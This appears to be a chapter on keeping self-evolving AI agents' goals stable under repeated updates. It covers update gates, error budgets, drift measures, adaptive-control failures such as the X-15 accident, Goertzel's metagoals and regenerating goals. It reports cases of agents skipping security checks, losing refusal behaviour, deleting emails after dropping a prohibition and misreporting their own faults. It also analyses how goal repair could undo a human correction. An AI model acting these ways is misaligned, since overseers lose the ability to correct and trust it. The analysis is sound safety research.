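GPT-5.1 resisted pressure to abandon its goal but adopted a new goal when the system prompt changed, so resisting drift did not prevent correction in this case. It could tell the two situations apart because the pressure came through ordinary messages and the new goal came through the system prompt, which only the researchers could edit. An agent that rewrites its own system prompt would lose that distinction.

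## Testing updates before they take effect

Developers can check each update from outside the agent before installing it, so they don't have to rely on the agent to protect its own goals. Such a check is called a gate. Every gate lets some faults through, and even at a low error rate, faults accumulate over a long series of updates.

### The steps of a gate

Suppose the household assistant proposes a new rule for its memory: when someone asks where a family member is, give the reason for the trip as well. A gate would handle the proposal like this:

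1. The assistant submits the rule with a record of the experiences behind it.
2. The gate software installs the rule in a copy of the assistant. The copy runs in a sandbox, where it cannot send real messages.
3. The current version and the copy answer the same new questions, to show whether the rule makes answers more useful.
4. Both take a second set of tests for behaviour that should stay the same. The copy fails here, because it explains that the grandfather is out on Tuesday to visit the heart clinic.
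5. The gate applies its acceptance rule and rejects the update.
6. If the copy had passed, the gate would have installed it and saved the old version for rollback.

Chen and colleagues treat proposing, selecting and installing an update as separate steps, because success at one task does not mean an agent should be allowed to apply the lesson everywhere. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes but has not built a system in which the agent cannot write to the tests, the evaluator or the register of working versions. A new version would have to beat the old one by a set margin on unseen tasks and also reach a minimum safety score. If the evaluator were uncertain, the update would not take effect.

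A gate can detect only the changes its tests cover. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment with the coding agent mini-swe-agent, in which the agent's ordinary software tests rejected 25.3% of revisions that changed its behaviour. Test suites chosen by an automated search rejected 59.9%, but also rejected 4% of harmless revisions.

### Proof, statistical confidence and benchmark scores

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest acceptance rule in 2003. His Gödel machine is a theoretical program that may rewrite any of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that making the change now is more useful than keeping its current code and continuing to search for a better change.

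Uncertainty about the world does not rule out such proofs, because the axioms may include probabilities. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) write in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that the practical obstacle is getting a suitable model and proof for a complex learning system. The household assistant, for instance, would need a mathematical model of the family before it could prove anything about a new privacy rule.

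Wu and colleagues replace the proof with statistical evidence. Their Statistical Gödel Machine accepts an update only if fresh tests show an improvement, and it limits the chance of ever accepting an update that doesn't improve the system.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, relies on benchmark scores instead. It keeps an archive of modified agents and uses their scores to guide further modifications. Pu and colleagues report that SICA, a similar system that edits its own code, raised its success rate on 50 real software problems from 17% to a best of 53% over 15 edits, at a cost of about $7,000. With only 50 problems, a score near 53% has a standard error of about seven points, so choosing the version with the highest score partly selects for luck.

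| Standard | What an update needs | What the standard guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | A proof that changing now is better than carrying on | Every accepted change is useful, if the axioms are true | A formal model of the agent and its surroundings |
| Statistical confidence | Fresh evidence of improvement | A limit on the chance of ever accepting a change that does not help, by the chosen measure | Many tests, and some good updates rejected |
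| Benchmark score | A good score on a set of tasks | Nothing beyond the score itself | Benchmark runs, and more undetected faults |

Results on individual tasks are noisy even when the average is steady. *VISE* (2026) twice compared an agent that used self-written skills with the same agent without them. The average gain was about 25 points out of 100 both times, but of the 36 tasks that improved in at least one comparison, only 17 improved in both. A gate that accepted a change because it fixed one particular task would often be relying on a chance result.

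### A budget for errors

If each accepted update independently has a 1% chance of containing an undetected serious fault, the chance that at least one of 200 updates contains such a fault is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. An assistant that updated itself every night would reach 200 updates in less than seven months.

Wu and colleagues therefore set one error budget, δ, for the whole series. Before the kth test, the gate reserves a share αₖ, which is the largest chance it will allow of accepting an update that is no improvement. The shares must satisfy

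α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

The chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the chances of error in each test, so it stays within δ even if the errors are related. Rejected candidates also use up their shares of δ, because every test is another chance for a useless update to pass by luck. For the same reason, restarting the software must not reset the count of tests.

With δ = 5% and 200 tests, an equal share would be 0.025% per test. If the number of tests is unknown, the gate can assign the kth test αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)), and the sum of these shares never exceeds δ.

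One of Wu and colleagues' tests counts only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose there are 20 of these. A useless update would win about half of them by chance, so the gate requires more:

| Test | Wins needed with 1% allowed every time | Wins needed with equal shares of 5% | Wins needed with αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 16 | 18 | 15 |
| 10th | 16 | 18 | 18 |
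| 200th | 16 | 18 | 20 |

The stricter rule also blocks good updates. An improvement that wins 75% of these questions on average has a 41% chance of winning at least 16, but only a 9% chance of winning at least 18. With 100 such questions, the gate could accept the improvement about 95% of the time while keeping the same 0.025% limit. If the two versions differ on one question in ten, collecting those 100 takes 1,000 questions, or ten months at the family's usual rate.

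For a more general test, Wu and colleagues show that this number of questions is enough:

n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

μ is the true gain per question and β is the acceptable chance of missing it. In the family's case μ is 0.05, so with β = 10% the formula gives about 15,500 questions. It is cautious, since the simpler test needed only 1,000, but it shows what drives the cost. Cutting α from 1% to 0.025% adds 44% to the number of questions, whereas halving the gain multiplies it by four.

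A quick check is not enough to keep out changes that bring no improvement. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 series, each of 40 proposed changes to a numerical integration method. In one version of the task, the only check was eight test problems per proposal, and 76.5% of the series accepted at least one change that was no improvement. Their demonstration on a real learning system had only two proposals. The gate accepted the first and rejected the second.

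The budget covers only the measure that the developers chose, so they need separate tests for the behaviour they want to preserve. Rare faults are hard to find with such tests. An update that reveals someone's health news in one of every 1,000 answers, on average, would pass a 300-question privacy test 74% of the time. The guarantee also stops holding if the test conditions change or the agent can edit the gate.

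### What a gate catches and what it blocks

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, measured how agents trading in simulated markets made both kinds of mistake: accepting harmful updates and rejecting useful ones. The underlying model stayed fixed, but an agent could revise a document of trading skills after each of five episodes. The researchers compared an open policy with a gate that required better scores on validation tasks and limited losses on individual ones. They then tested every proposed revision, accepted or not, on tasks that had not been used in the decision.

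| Measure | Open policy | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Better updates missed | 0% | 16.5% |
| Accepted updates that helped on new tasks | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 69.0% | 47.2% |
| Agreement between validation and new tasks | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The gate halved the number of harmful updates, but its validation tasks predicted later performance no better than before. Lin and colleagues conclude that the gate made agents more stable mainly by accepting fewer updates. Agents with the gate still ended up performing better on new tasks, especially those set under altered conditions.

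When agents proposed four candidate updates instead of one, the best candidate improved, but the updates the selector chose did worse under altered conditions. A larger set of candidates also contains more that suit the validation tasks by chance, and a weak test cannot separate these from real improvements.

Tests of old behaviour can also block a necessary change. In one of Lin and colleagues' cases, the relation that governed the market had reversed. One candidate raised the score on the new task by 12.1 but lowered the average on earlier tasks by 2.9. Another gained 5.3 on the earlier tasks and lost 8.9 on the new one, yet had the best overall average. The gate rejected both because each did worse on too many individual tasks. Selecting by average would have installed the second candidate, which was the wrong one for the new market.

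Maya's sixteenth birthday causes the same problem, because the family's new privacy rule would count as a loss under tests written before then. Someone has to decide which old tests still apply.

### Measuring drift from the starting point

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) compares each version with the original rather than with the previous one. The researchers gave Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthful answering, and had it revise each answer for up to 20 cycles under three safeguards.

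The first is a goal drift index:

GDI = 0.38M + 0.29D + 0.21F + 0.12V

M is the change in meaning since the first answer, D is the shift in the overall distribution of answers, F is the change in format and V is the change in vocabulary. Sahoo and colleagues set the weights using 18 practice tasks and human labels of drift. The process stops if the index rises above 0.44.

The second safeguard checks the model's answers against constraints, such as producing valid code or not inventing facts. The software lists any violations in the next prompt so the model can correct them, and stops if an answer satisfies none of its constraints.

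The third estimates the risk that the next answer will fall more than a margin m below the best so far:

R = Φ((Q_best − m − Q_next) / σ)

Q_best is the best quality score so far, Q_next is the score predicted from the recent trend, σ measures how much scores have varied, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a best score of 0.80, a margin of 0.05, a prediction of 0.78 and σ = 0.04, the risk of a serious fall is 23%. The paper's main threshold is 0.803, so the process would continue until a serious fall was about 80% likely.

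| Domain | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthful answering | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

More than half of the violations were fabrications. Truthfulness improved least and drifted most, perhaps because an answer can become more fluent without becoming more accurate. Quality rarely fell, and 117 of the 170 recorded drops came from a single task on which the model alternated between two approaches.

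The experiment had no run without safeguards, so it cannot show that they prevented anything. The model revised its answers through prompts, with no lasting change to its parameters, so the experiment tested successive drafts more than self-evolution. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that settled down within the limit, with 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

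The index also measures the size of a change rather than its harm. Adding "at the heart clinic" to one of the household assistant's answers would change only a few words, while a harmless switch from paragraphs to lists could register as more drift. Sahoo and colleagues warn that if the original model was badly aligned, their index measures distance from a bad starting point.

### Small losses and worn-out tests

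A gate that compares each version only with the last can miss slow drift. Wu and colleagues point to earlier work on medical prediction models, where this is called "bio-creep". It happens when the approval rule accepts any new model that is not much worse than the current one. Suppose the household assistant keeps health news private 99% of the time, and the gate tolerates a loss of one percentage point per update. After 20 updates, the rate could fall to 79% even though the gate approved every update.

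A fixed minimum of 95% would stop the decline after four updates. Comparing the system with a frozen copy, like the fixed twins in SEABench, would also expose the decline. Neither method protects behaviour that the tests don't cover.

Tests become less useful as they are reused. Pu and colleagues note that repeated use can reveal information about supposedly hidden tasks, since each accepted update reflects what scored well on them. A scoring method can also stop distinguishing good answers from bad ones as a system improves. *EvoRS* (2026) describes reward systems that separate answers well early in training but poorly later. If nearly every answer scores 9.8 out of 10, the scores provide little basis for choosing between two versions of a system.

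*Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026) examines agents whose model and library of skills improve each other. It finds that the model becomes more sensitive to changes in the skills as joint training continues. Developers can miss this because they usually test the model with the library it trained on, while after release the skills may change more often than the model. The paper proposes tests in which the skills are reworded without changing their meaning, or deliberately corrupted.

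### Evaluators that change with the system

Tests that are no longer useful can be replaced with new ones, and some systems write their own. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) describes models that train on their own judgements and others that revise their marking criteria as their answers change. But if the pass rate then rises from 60% to 80%, either the agent has improved or the evaluator has become more lenient. Re-marking the old version's answers with the new evaluator would show which. If 80% of those answers now pass too, the agent has not improved.

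Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, studied agents that evolve their skills and their evaluation metric together. Pu and colleagues cite this work for the danger that graders become more permissive while the agent's abilities stay the same. Zhang and colleagues note that many real tasks have no reliable metric. Their method builds one from small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of flaw. It trains the combined detectors to agree with ten reference items and uses consensus on unlabelled outputs to stabilise the metric. A second reference set, not used in training, provides an independent check.

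People can inspect the resulting metric, whereas a language-model judge's verdict is opaque. But ten items cover very little, and agreement among the detectors cannot correct a mistake they all share. Pu and colleagues describe two linked systems, one that wrote problems and one that solved them, which increasingly agreed on wrong answers.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets evaluators change only at set times. Evaluators and scoring rules stay fixed between those times, so scores remain comparable. A new evaluator can replace the old one only after a comparison on a fixed set of examples with objective or human labels. The system deletes records that depended on the old evaluator and re-evaluates earlier agents when it needs their scores. This care matters because, as Chen and colleagues explain, a complete log of updates can fail to show drift if the criterion used to select those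 updates has changed.

Another proposal, in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), scores the evaluator itself:

fitness = discrimination × reliability × transfer × independence

The four factors, each between 0 and 1, measure whether the evaluator separates models, gives the same scores when repeated, still separates models in an unfamiliar area, and measures something different on each of its scales. Fitness is the product of these factors, so an evaluator that gives every model the same score has a fitness of zero, however consistent it is. But none of the factors measures whether the scores are correct, so an evaluator that reliably preferred confident answers could have high fitness. Its scores would still need to be checked against correct answers or human judgements.

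### Filters and saved versions

A system that trains on its own output also needs to have that output checked first. Pu and colleagues describe filters that keep failed attempts from being used in training as examples of success. If 10% of a model's solutions are wrong and a checker catches 90% of the errors without rejecting correct solutions, about 1% of the remaining examples are wrong. A checker that made the same mistakes as the model would catch far fewer errors, and Pu and colleagues report that unreliable checks can reverse improvement.

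A filter also doesn't protect behaviour it doesn't check. Absolute-Zero checked every answer by running code, but its models became less cautious about harmful requests. Preserving that caution would have required separate training examples of refusals, checked by a different rule.

Saved versions let developers return to an earlier state and stop updating sooner. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) shows a question-answering system that improved for a few rounds and then levelled off, although its program continued to round 40. The paper's stopping rule ended the run at round 4 and selected the version saved at round 1, which did about as well on unseen questions. If each update had a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, 40 updates would have a 33% chance of introducing at least one, so the extra rounds would have added risk for almost no gain.

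Rollback works best when the whole system is saved together. Suppose the assistant stores a bad rule in its memory, builds the rule into a tool and writes a summary based on the tool's results. Deleting the memory entry would leave the tool and the summary in place. Chen and colleagues found little research on whether repairs correct everything derived from a faulty update, or whether the fault returns once the agent starts learning again. Restoring an older version also discards any good updates made since, and it cannot undo what the assistant has already said.

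## Repair between updates and limits on the speed of change

Repair moves a system back towards its reference while it keeps learning, so developers don't have to discard every update since the last good version. Whether repair can keep up depends on how much each update disturbs the system and how soon the next one follows. Engineers encountered this problem decades ago in adaptive control, the study of controllers that adjust their own settings while they run.

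### A controller that tunes itself too far

Let x be the distance of some quantity from its set point, u the controller's correction, and d a steady outside push, such as a draught that keeps cooling a room. A simple self-tuning controller follows three equations, in which a dot means a rate of change:

ẋ = u + d

u = −kx

k̇ = x²

The correction is proportional to the error, and its strength k is called the gain. The third equation is the update rule, which raises the gain whenever there is an error, on the assumption that a remaining error means the correction is too weak.

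If d = 1, the error never reaches zero, because the controller produces a correction only when there is an error. The error settles near 1/k, where the correction cancels the push. The gain k then rises at about 1/k², so after time t it is roughly (3t)^(1/3).

| Time | Gain | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 72 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 243 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 333 | 10 | 0.10 |

Now suppose each correction takes effect after a delay of 0.157. This kind of feedback becomes unstable when the gain multiplied by the delay exceeds π/2, or about 1.57, because corrections start to arrive after the error has reversed. Anyone watching only the error would see steady improvement until the gain reaches that limit, near k = 10 at about t = 333. After that, the swings in the error grow, and larger errors raise the gain faster. The rule cannot lower the gain again.

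A household assistant could fail in the same way if each complaint made it react more strongly to the next. Complaints would become rarer for months, until a single remark from Maya made it stop telling anyone anything.

### The X-15 accident

Major Michael Adams died on November 15, 1967, when his X-15-3, a rocket-powered research aircraft, broke up in flight. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

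The system, Honeywell's MH-96, had to work in air that thinned almost to nothing at the top of each flight. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 raised its gain until the controls began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. It was reliable over 65 flights, and during re-entry it damped the aircraft's motion better than the fixed-gain system in the other two X-15s. But the gain often strayed from the value at which oscillation began. Electrical noise and pilots' commands pushed it down, and during re-entry, slack in the mechanical controls delayed the drop in gain, leaving it too high.

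Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the last flight:

1. At 10:31:07, a minute after launch, the motor of an experiment in the wing-tip pod began arcing. It disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes.
2. At 10:32:28, Adams reported that he had lost the pitch and roll dampers. Ground control went on telling him that the flight looked good.
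3. At 10:33:05, he took manual control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air. The evidence suggests that he forgot to disengage the MH-96.
4. At 10:34:01, he reported a spin.
5. At 10:34:30, the aircraft came out of the spin into an upside-down dive.
6. At 10:34:37, the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself. It swung the control surfaces to their limits as fast as they could move.
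7. At 10:34:54, the aircraft began to break up.

According to NASA's history of the flight, Adams had a good chance of pulling out of the dive before the oscillation began. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation caused the loads that destroyed the aircraft, but they trace the accident to the arcing motor, which nobody had tested for flight conditions. They also think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction.

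Unlike the controller in the equations, the MH-96 could lower its gain when it detected oscillation. On two earlier flights, however, large signals saturated its electronics and prevented it from detecting the oscillation. The gain then rose above the critical value, and the pilot briefly lost control in roll. Pitch and roll also shared the same control surfaces, so saturation in one could remove control of the other. NASA says this happened again after the final spin.

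*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) simulated the flight with one control surface assumed to have lost 80% of its effect. The simulation reproduced the slow turn off course, the spin and the limit cycle, but not the recovery from the spin. A modern adaptive controller completed the same simulated flight, and the paper concluded that all 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. One simulation of an assumed fault is too little evidence for that claim. Barshi and colleagues' narrower claim, that switching off the MH-96 would probably have prevented the limit cycle, is easier to defend. A self-evolving system needs a similar switch that can stop its updates even when its own monitoring has failed.

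### Rohrs's counterexamples and the standard fixes

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) recounts how researchers learned to prove that adaptive controllers were stable. The early "MIT rule" changed a setting in whatever direction reduced the current error, and it could become unstable when the adjustment lagged behind the measurement. From the 1960s, researchers replaced it with rules derived from Lyapunov functions.

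A Lyapunov function is a single number, calculated from the state of a system, that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and never rises as the system runs. The height of a marble rolling to rest in a bowl is a rough picture of one. For the self-tuning controller with no delay, let K be any fixed positive gain and take

V = x² + (k − K)²

With no outside push, V changes at a rate of −2Kx², which is never positive, so the error and the gain both stay bounded. With a push d, the rate becomes 2x(d − Kx), which is positive whenever x lies between 0 and d/K. The guarantee therefore fails when the error is small, and the gain slowly rises in that range.

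In 1982 Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed how serious such gaps were. In their best-known example, the designer treats the system as one slow process, although it also contains a part about 15 times faster. The full system with feedback is stable only while the gain stays below about 17. Adaptive rules proven stable for the slow part could push the gain past this limit if the command oscillated at the frequency where the system responds half a cycle late. A small, persistent disturbance in the measurements could also make the gain drift upward until the system failed. Annaswamy and Fradkov credit this work with showing that neither the MIT rule nor the Lyapunov-based rules were robust enough.

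Engineers responded with three standard changes to the update rule. The table shows each one applied to the controller that has a delay of 0.157 and becomes unstable at a gain of 10.

| Fix | New rule for the gain | Gain and error if d = 1 | Gain if d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | k̇ = x² | Gain rises without limit | Passes 10 at about t = 37 |
| Leakage | k̇ = x² − 0.008k | 5 and 0.2 | Heads for 10.4 |
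| Dead zone | k̇ = x², but only while the error is above 0.2 | 5 and 0.2 | Heads for 15 |
| Projection | k̇ = x², but k may not exceed 8 | 8 and 0.125 | 8 |

Leakage lets the gain decay unless errors keep renewing it. A dead zone makes the rule ignore small errors, much as the trigger in Ashby's homeostat did. Both work when the push is as strong as the designer expected, but a push three times as strong takes the gain past the limit. Projection keeps the gain inside a fixed range, so the stronger push only raises the error, to 0.375. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) proves that projection keeps simple adaptive systems bounded for a whole class of ignored dynamics, and shows this on Rohrs's example. The designer still has to know enough about those dynamics to choose a safe range.

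All three have counterparts in a self-evolving agent. Memories could lose influence unless later experience confirmed them, the agent could skip updates when its feedback was within ordinary variation, or developers could prevent any update from changing certain settings. Each has a drawback. With leakage, the assistant might forget an emergency rule that it needs once a year. With a dead zone, it would never respond to a mild complaint that the grandfather makes every week.

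Engineers can also leave the rule alone and vary the commands enough to keep revealing how the system behaves, a condition known as persistent excitation. If nobody asks an assistant about health, it gets no evidence on whether its rule about health still works. Test questions could supply that evidence.

### How much repair each update needs

None of these fixes brings back behaviour that has already drifted. For that, let D be the size of the drift from the reference. Suppose each update adds at most δ, and each repair step multiplies the drift by ρ, a number between 0 and 1. With n repair steps between updates, the drift just after one update becomes, just after the next,

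D′ = ρⁿD + δ

Over many updates it approaches a ceiling of

δ / (1 − ρⁿ)

For δ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, so that each repair step removes a tenth of the drift, the ceilings are:

| Repair steps between updates | Ceiling on drift |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.5 |

Without repair, 200 updates could produce a drift of 200, but ten repair steps after each update keep the drift near 1.5 no matter how many updates follow.

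The formula also limits how quickly updates can follow one another. If drift above 5 is unacceptable, updates of size 1 need at least three repair steps between them, and updates of size 3 need nine. An update of size 5 or more is too large on any schedule. A gate that measured the current drift could be more flexible. At a drift of 3.5, it would have to block an update of size 2, but after two repair steps the drift would be about 2.8, and the same update would keep it below 5.

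If each repair step also adds an error of up to 0.1, the ceiling on drift rises by 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, and no schedule removes that extra drift. Drift that the reference doesn't cover is a worse problem. If every update also adds 0.05 of drift in some behaviour that nobody tests, repair doesn't correct it, and it reaches 10 after 200 updates.

Repair can also be too strong if it acts on old measurements. Suppose the household assistant sends ten too many updates a week about where people are. Each month, the developers subtract the full excess they measured the month before. The monthly deviation from what the family wants then runs 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and so on, forever. If they subtracted half the measured excess each time, the swings would die out. Faster measurement would also help, but a family may need months to notice what bothers it.

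### Dwell time

Control theorists have studied a closely related question in switched systems, which change from one set of rules to another as they run. Even if a system is stable under each set of rules on its own, rapid switching can make it unstable, because each switch may disturb it again before it has recovered from the last. In the 1990s A. Stephen Morse and others worked out the minimum time between switches that keeps such a system stable, which they called the dwell time.

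The usual proof gives each set of rules its own Lyapunov function. Between switches, the current function falls. At a switch, the new function may give a higher number for the same state, by a factor of up to μ. If each step multiplies the number by ρ, the system is stable when

n > ln μ / ln(1/ρ)

With μ = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the system needs at least seven steps between switches. João Hespanha and Morse later showed that the gaps only need to be long enough on average, so a system can stay stable after two switches in quick succession if longer gaps make up for them. By the same reasoning, developers could install two urgent security fixes on one night and then wait longer before the next update.

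The factor μ matters because an update to a self-evolving system can magnify old drift as well as add new drift. For example, a new tool may apply a slightly faulty privacy rule to twice as many conversations. If each update doubles the existing drift and then adds 1, the ceiling on drift is 1/(1 − 2 × 0.9ⁿ), where n is the number of repair steps between updates. The ceiling is 3.3 with ten repair steps and 23 with seven, and there is no ceiling with six or fewer.

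Engineers can calculate μ and ρ for a circuit or an aircraft from equations. Developers of a language-model agent would have to estimate them from experiments, and the next update might be of a kind they had not tested.

### Goertzel's metagoals

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, applies related mathematics to a system's goals. He expects an advanced system to find ways around any fixed part or guardrail. He would therefore give it a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change. If G(t) stands for the goals at time t, and d measures the distance between two sets of goals, the metagoal is

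d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N))

where N is a fixed interval and c is less than 1. Each change of goals must be smaller than the one before. If the first change has size 1 and c = 0.9, all the changes together add up to less than 10.

This limits how far the goals can move but does not pull them back, so the system could settle on any goals within that distance of the original ones. Goertzel also expects outside events to keep disturbing the goals, so that changes level off at some small size instead of vanishing. These small changes can add up. If 10,000 of them each had a size of 0.1 and a random direction, they would typically move the goals a distance of 10.

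Goertzel argues that such a system would nevertheless approach a single long-run equilibrium, because the metagoal makes different starting states converge. His condition doesn't establish this, because it only compares a system's goals with its own earlier goals. An assistant devoted to privacy and another devoted to openness could both change their goals less and less and remain as far apart as they began.

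He calls his treatment semi-formal and lists seven ways the argument could fail. The system might put too little effort into the metagoal, or rare events might cause large jumps. The distance d might leave out something important. The system might also modify itself over time in ways that get around the metagoal. This danger seems greater in his later versions, where the system may revise the metagoal and even d itself. His second aim, which he calls moderated goal evolution, allows the goals to keep changing at a modest pace. He suggests a system could allow this when conditions seem safe and return to strict stability when they are uncertain.

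### Goals that grow back

In July 2026 Goertzel, in *Goals That Grow Back*, added the missing pull. He asks what would happen if someone deleted the sentence that states an AI system's goal, and distinguishes three cases:

- A stored goal exists as a sentence somewhere in the system. Deleting the sentence removes the goal.
- A stable goal survives the system's deliberate changes to itself, because some rule stops those changes from drifting away from it.
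- A possessed goal grows back after damage. The system's memories and habits rebuild it, and the rebuilt goal controls behaviour again.

For possession, he imagines a Lyapunov function that is zero when the goal is fully in control and rises as parts of the goal go missing. The system's ordinary operation must lower it, and damage must raise it only in proportion to the size of the damage. Its natural unit is the expected time to recovery.

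Goertzel argues that a system needs both a gate for deliberate changes and what he calls a weave, the network of memories and connections from which a goal can regrow. Even a perfect gate does nothing about forgetting, corruption or tampering, so without a weave the goal fades at a steady rate. If the system has a perfect weave but no gate, it can still fail after one approved change that is too large to recover from. With both, total drift stays under a ceiling as long as repair between changes removes more drift than the next change and any damage add. This is the same condition as in the drift formula, so longer pauses again allow larger changes.

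In his design for OmegaClaw, an agent system that combines language models with a symbolic memory, each core value has its own region of memory. Repair rules restate the value if its statement is missing, and reconnect it if it no longer affects decisions. Developers would check that the rules rebuild the same value regardless of the order in which they run. Repair would also need a guaranteed share of computing resources, because an attacker could otherwise destroy a value by depriving the repair process of them.

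Goertzel proposes testing the theory by copying an agent into a sandbox, damaging one of its goals and timing the recovery. The damage could be deleting the statement of the goal, erasing some of the memories that support it or cutting its links to action. Repeating the test with more damage each time would show how much the goal can recover from, which he calls its regenerative depth. The tests should also include kinds of damage not used in the first measurements, to check whether regenerative depth predicts recovery from them.

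These experiments had not yet been run in July, and no results appear to have followed. Goertzel's August 2026 post, *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, describes a large set of environments that his team had yet to build for testing self-improving agents. He hypothesizes that such agents would get better and better at improving themselves. He also states that OmegaClaw agents can already have goals, but this is untested too.

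*Wild Times in the AGI Lab* describes an agent that failed to detect its own need for repair. Goertzel reports that an OmegaClaw agent in his laboratory reviewed seven of its beliefs about itself and found none of them inflated, but a colleague then challenged it and exposed several that were. The agent put the number at five in one message and two in another, so the episode is only an anecdote. It led to a sounder mathematical argument that no penalty can make an agent avoid a kind of fault that its checks never detect. The agent proposed scheduled audits that would compare its beliefs across contexts, whether or not it suspected a problem. It had written code for them, but when Goertzel last asked, the code was not yet running in its main loop.

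### Repairing language-model agents

*Dynamics of Hidden Learning Structure* offers a definition of successful repair that fits agents now in use. This 2026 paper treats a repair as an action f that changes the system's state from s to f(s), and requires that

- B(f(s)) = B(s), where B measures the behaviour to protect;
- R(f(s)) falls within an acceptable range, where R measures the behaviour to repair;
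- the cost of f stays within a set budget.

The developers must choose both measures before they see which repair succeeds. They may leave the system alone, but that doesn't count as a repair. For the household assistant, B might cover medicine reminders, and R might be the share of health questions it answers with "ask him".

The experiments by Shao and colleagues on self-evolving agents allow a rough estimate of ρ for three remedies. Dividing the loss that remained after a remedy by the original loss gives:

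| Remedy | Safe behaviour lost to self-evolution | Still missing after the remedy | Estimated ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model on 1,000 safety examples | 4.5 points | 1.25 points | 0.28 |
| Telling the agent that its notes are only for reference | 45.0 points | 32.5 points | 0.72 |
| Adding a safety instruction to the workflow | 30.7 points | 23.2 points | 0.76 |

If every further round of self-evolution did the same damage, and one application of the remedy followed each round, the trained model's loss would level off at about 6 points. For the agent with notes, the formula gives a ceiling of 162 points. This is more than the 99.4 points it had to lose, so it would eventually stop refusing malicious requests.

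These estimates are crude, because Shao and colleagues tried each remedy once and the 1.25 points in the first row amount to five requests out of 400. An instruction also differs from a repair step, because adding it a second time would probably do little. The instruction leaves the notes in place, so their full effect could return if it dropped out of the agent's context.

Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish stopping a harmful event from repairing its cause. They point out that a single success proves an attack works, whereas proof of recovery has to cover every place where the bad influence could become active again.

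Re-anchoring restates the original goal to the agent, as the inner loop in Wang and colleagues' Agent Cybernetics does. How well this works depends on the model. In Menon and colleagues' test with an inherited portfolio, some models kept drifting even with the goal in their prompts.

Retraining on reference data acts on the model itself and can be repeated, but it repairs only what the data cover. Further ordinary learning does not replace this retraining. Roesner and Kohno's system had learned to skip security checks and kept skipping them through further rounds on clean tasks, so ρ was 1 for that fault.

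Pruning the memories that cause trouble can also remove ones that prevent it. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that compresses a long history may drop an instruction such as "Do not delete any emails" and later delete some. Pruning by frequency of use would be especially risky, since an agent may seldom need its most important prohibitions. Developers could keep such rules in a separate file that the agent never summarises, and repeat the safety tests after each pruning.

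No experiment described here alternates updates and repairs over a long period, so nobody knows whether δ and ρ stay roughly constant in a language-model agent. Researchers could estimate both from the first 20 rounds, predict the ceiling on drift, and compare it with the drift measured after 200 rounds.

### When repair undoes a correction

A repair process treats any difference from its reference as damage. One reader of Goertzel's July post objected that the dial does not distinguish damage from a justified revision of the goal, so a system that truly possessed a value could undo a correction to it.

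Under the drift formula, this could happen quickly. Suppose the family decides that health news is now private and changes the assistant's rule, which moves its behaviour a distance of 5 from the old reference. If each repair step still removes a tenth of the remaining distance, ten steps will undo about 65% of the family's change. The assistant wouldn't need to object or plan to resist, and each step would be recorded as a successful repair.

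High regenerative depth therefore means that a value, good or bad, would survive accidents, attacks and attempts to remove it. For example, an assistant would be hard to correct if it had learned from the parents' ratings to disclose too much and had built that habit into its memories and tools.

Goertzel accepts that goals should change, as long as they change under supervision. If a value depends on a part of the system, he also wants any change to that part to come with a map from the old structure to the new one, so that repair rules can reattach the value in the right place. The map helps when the structure changes but the value stays the same. When the value itself changes, people have to replace the reference and deal with the old memories from which the earlier value could regrow. They should suspend repair of that value until they have finished.

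Developers could use the proposed damage tests to check whether the correction had succeeded. After the family's change, they would copy the assistant, delete the new rule about health from the copy and let the repair process run. If the new rule returned, the correction would have succeeded. If the old one returned instead, the assistant would have followed the new rule only until something disturbed it.

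## Changing the targets: social norms, law and authority

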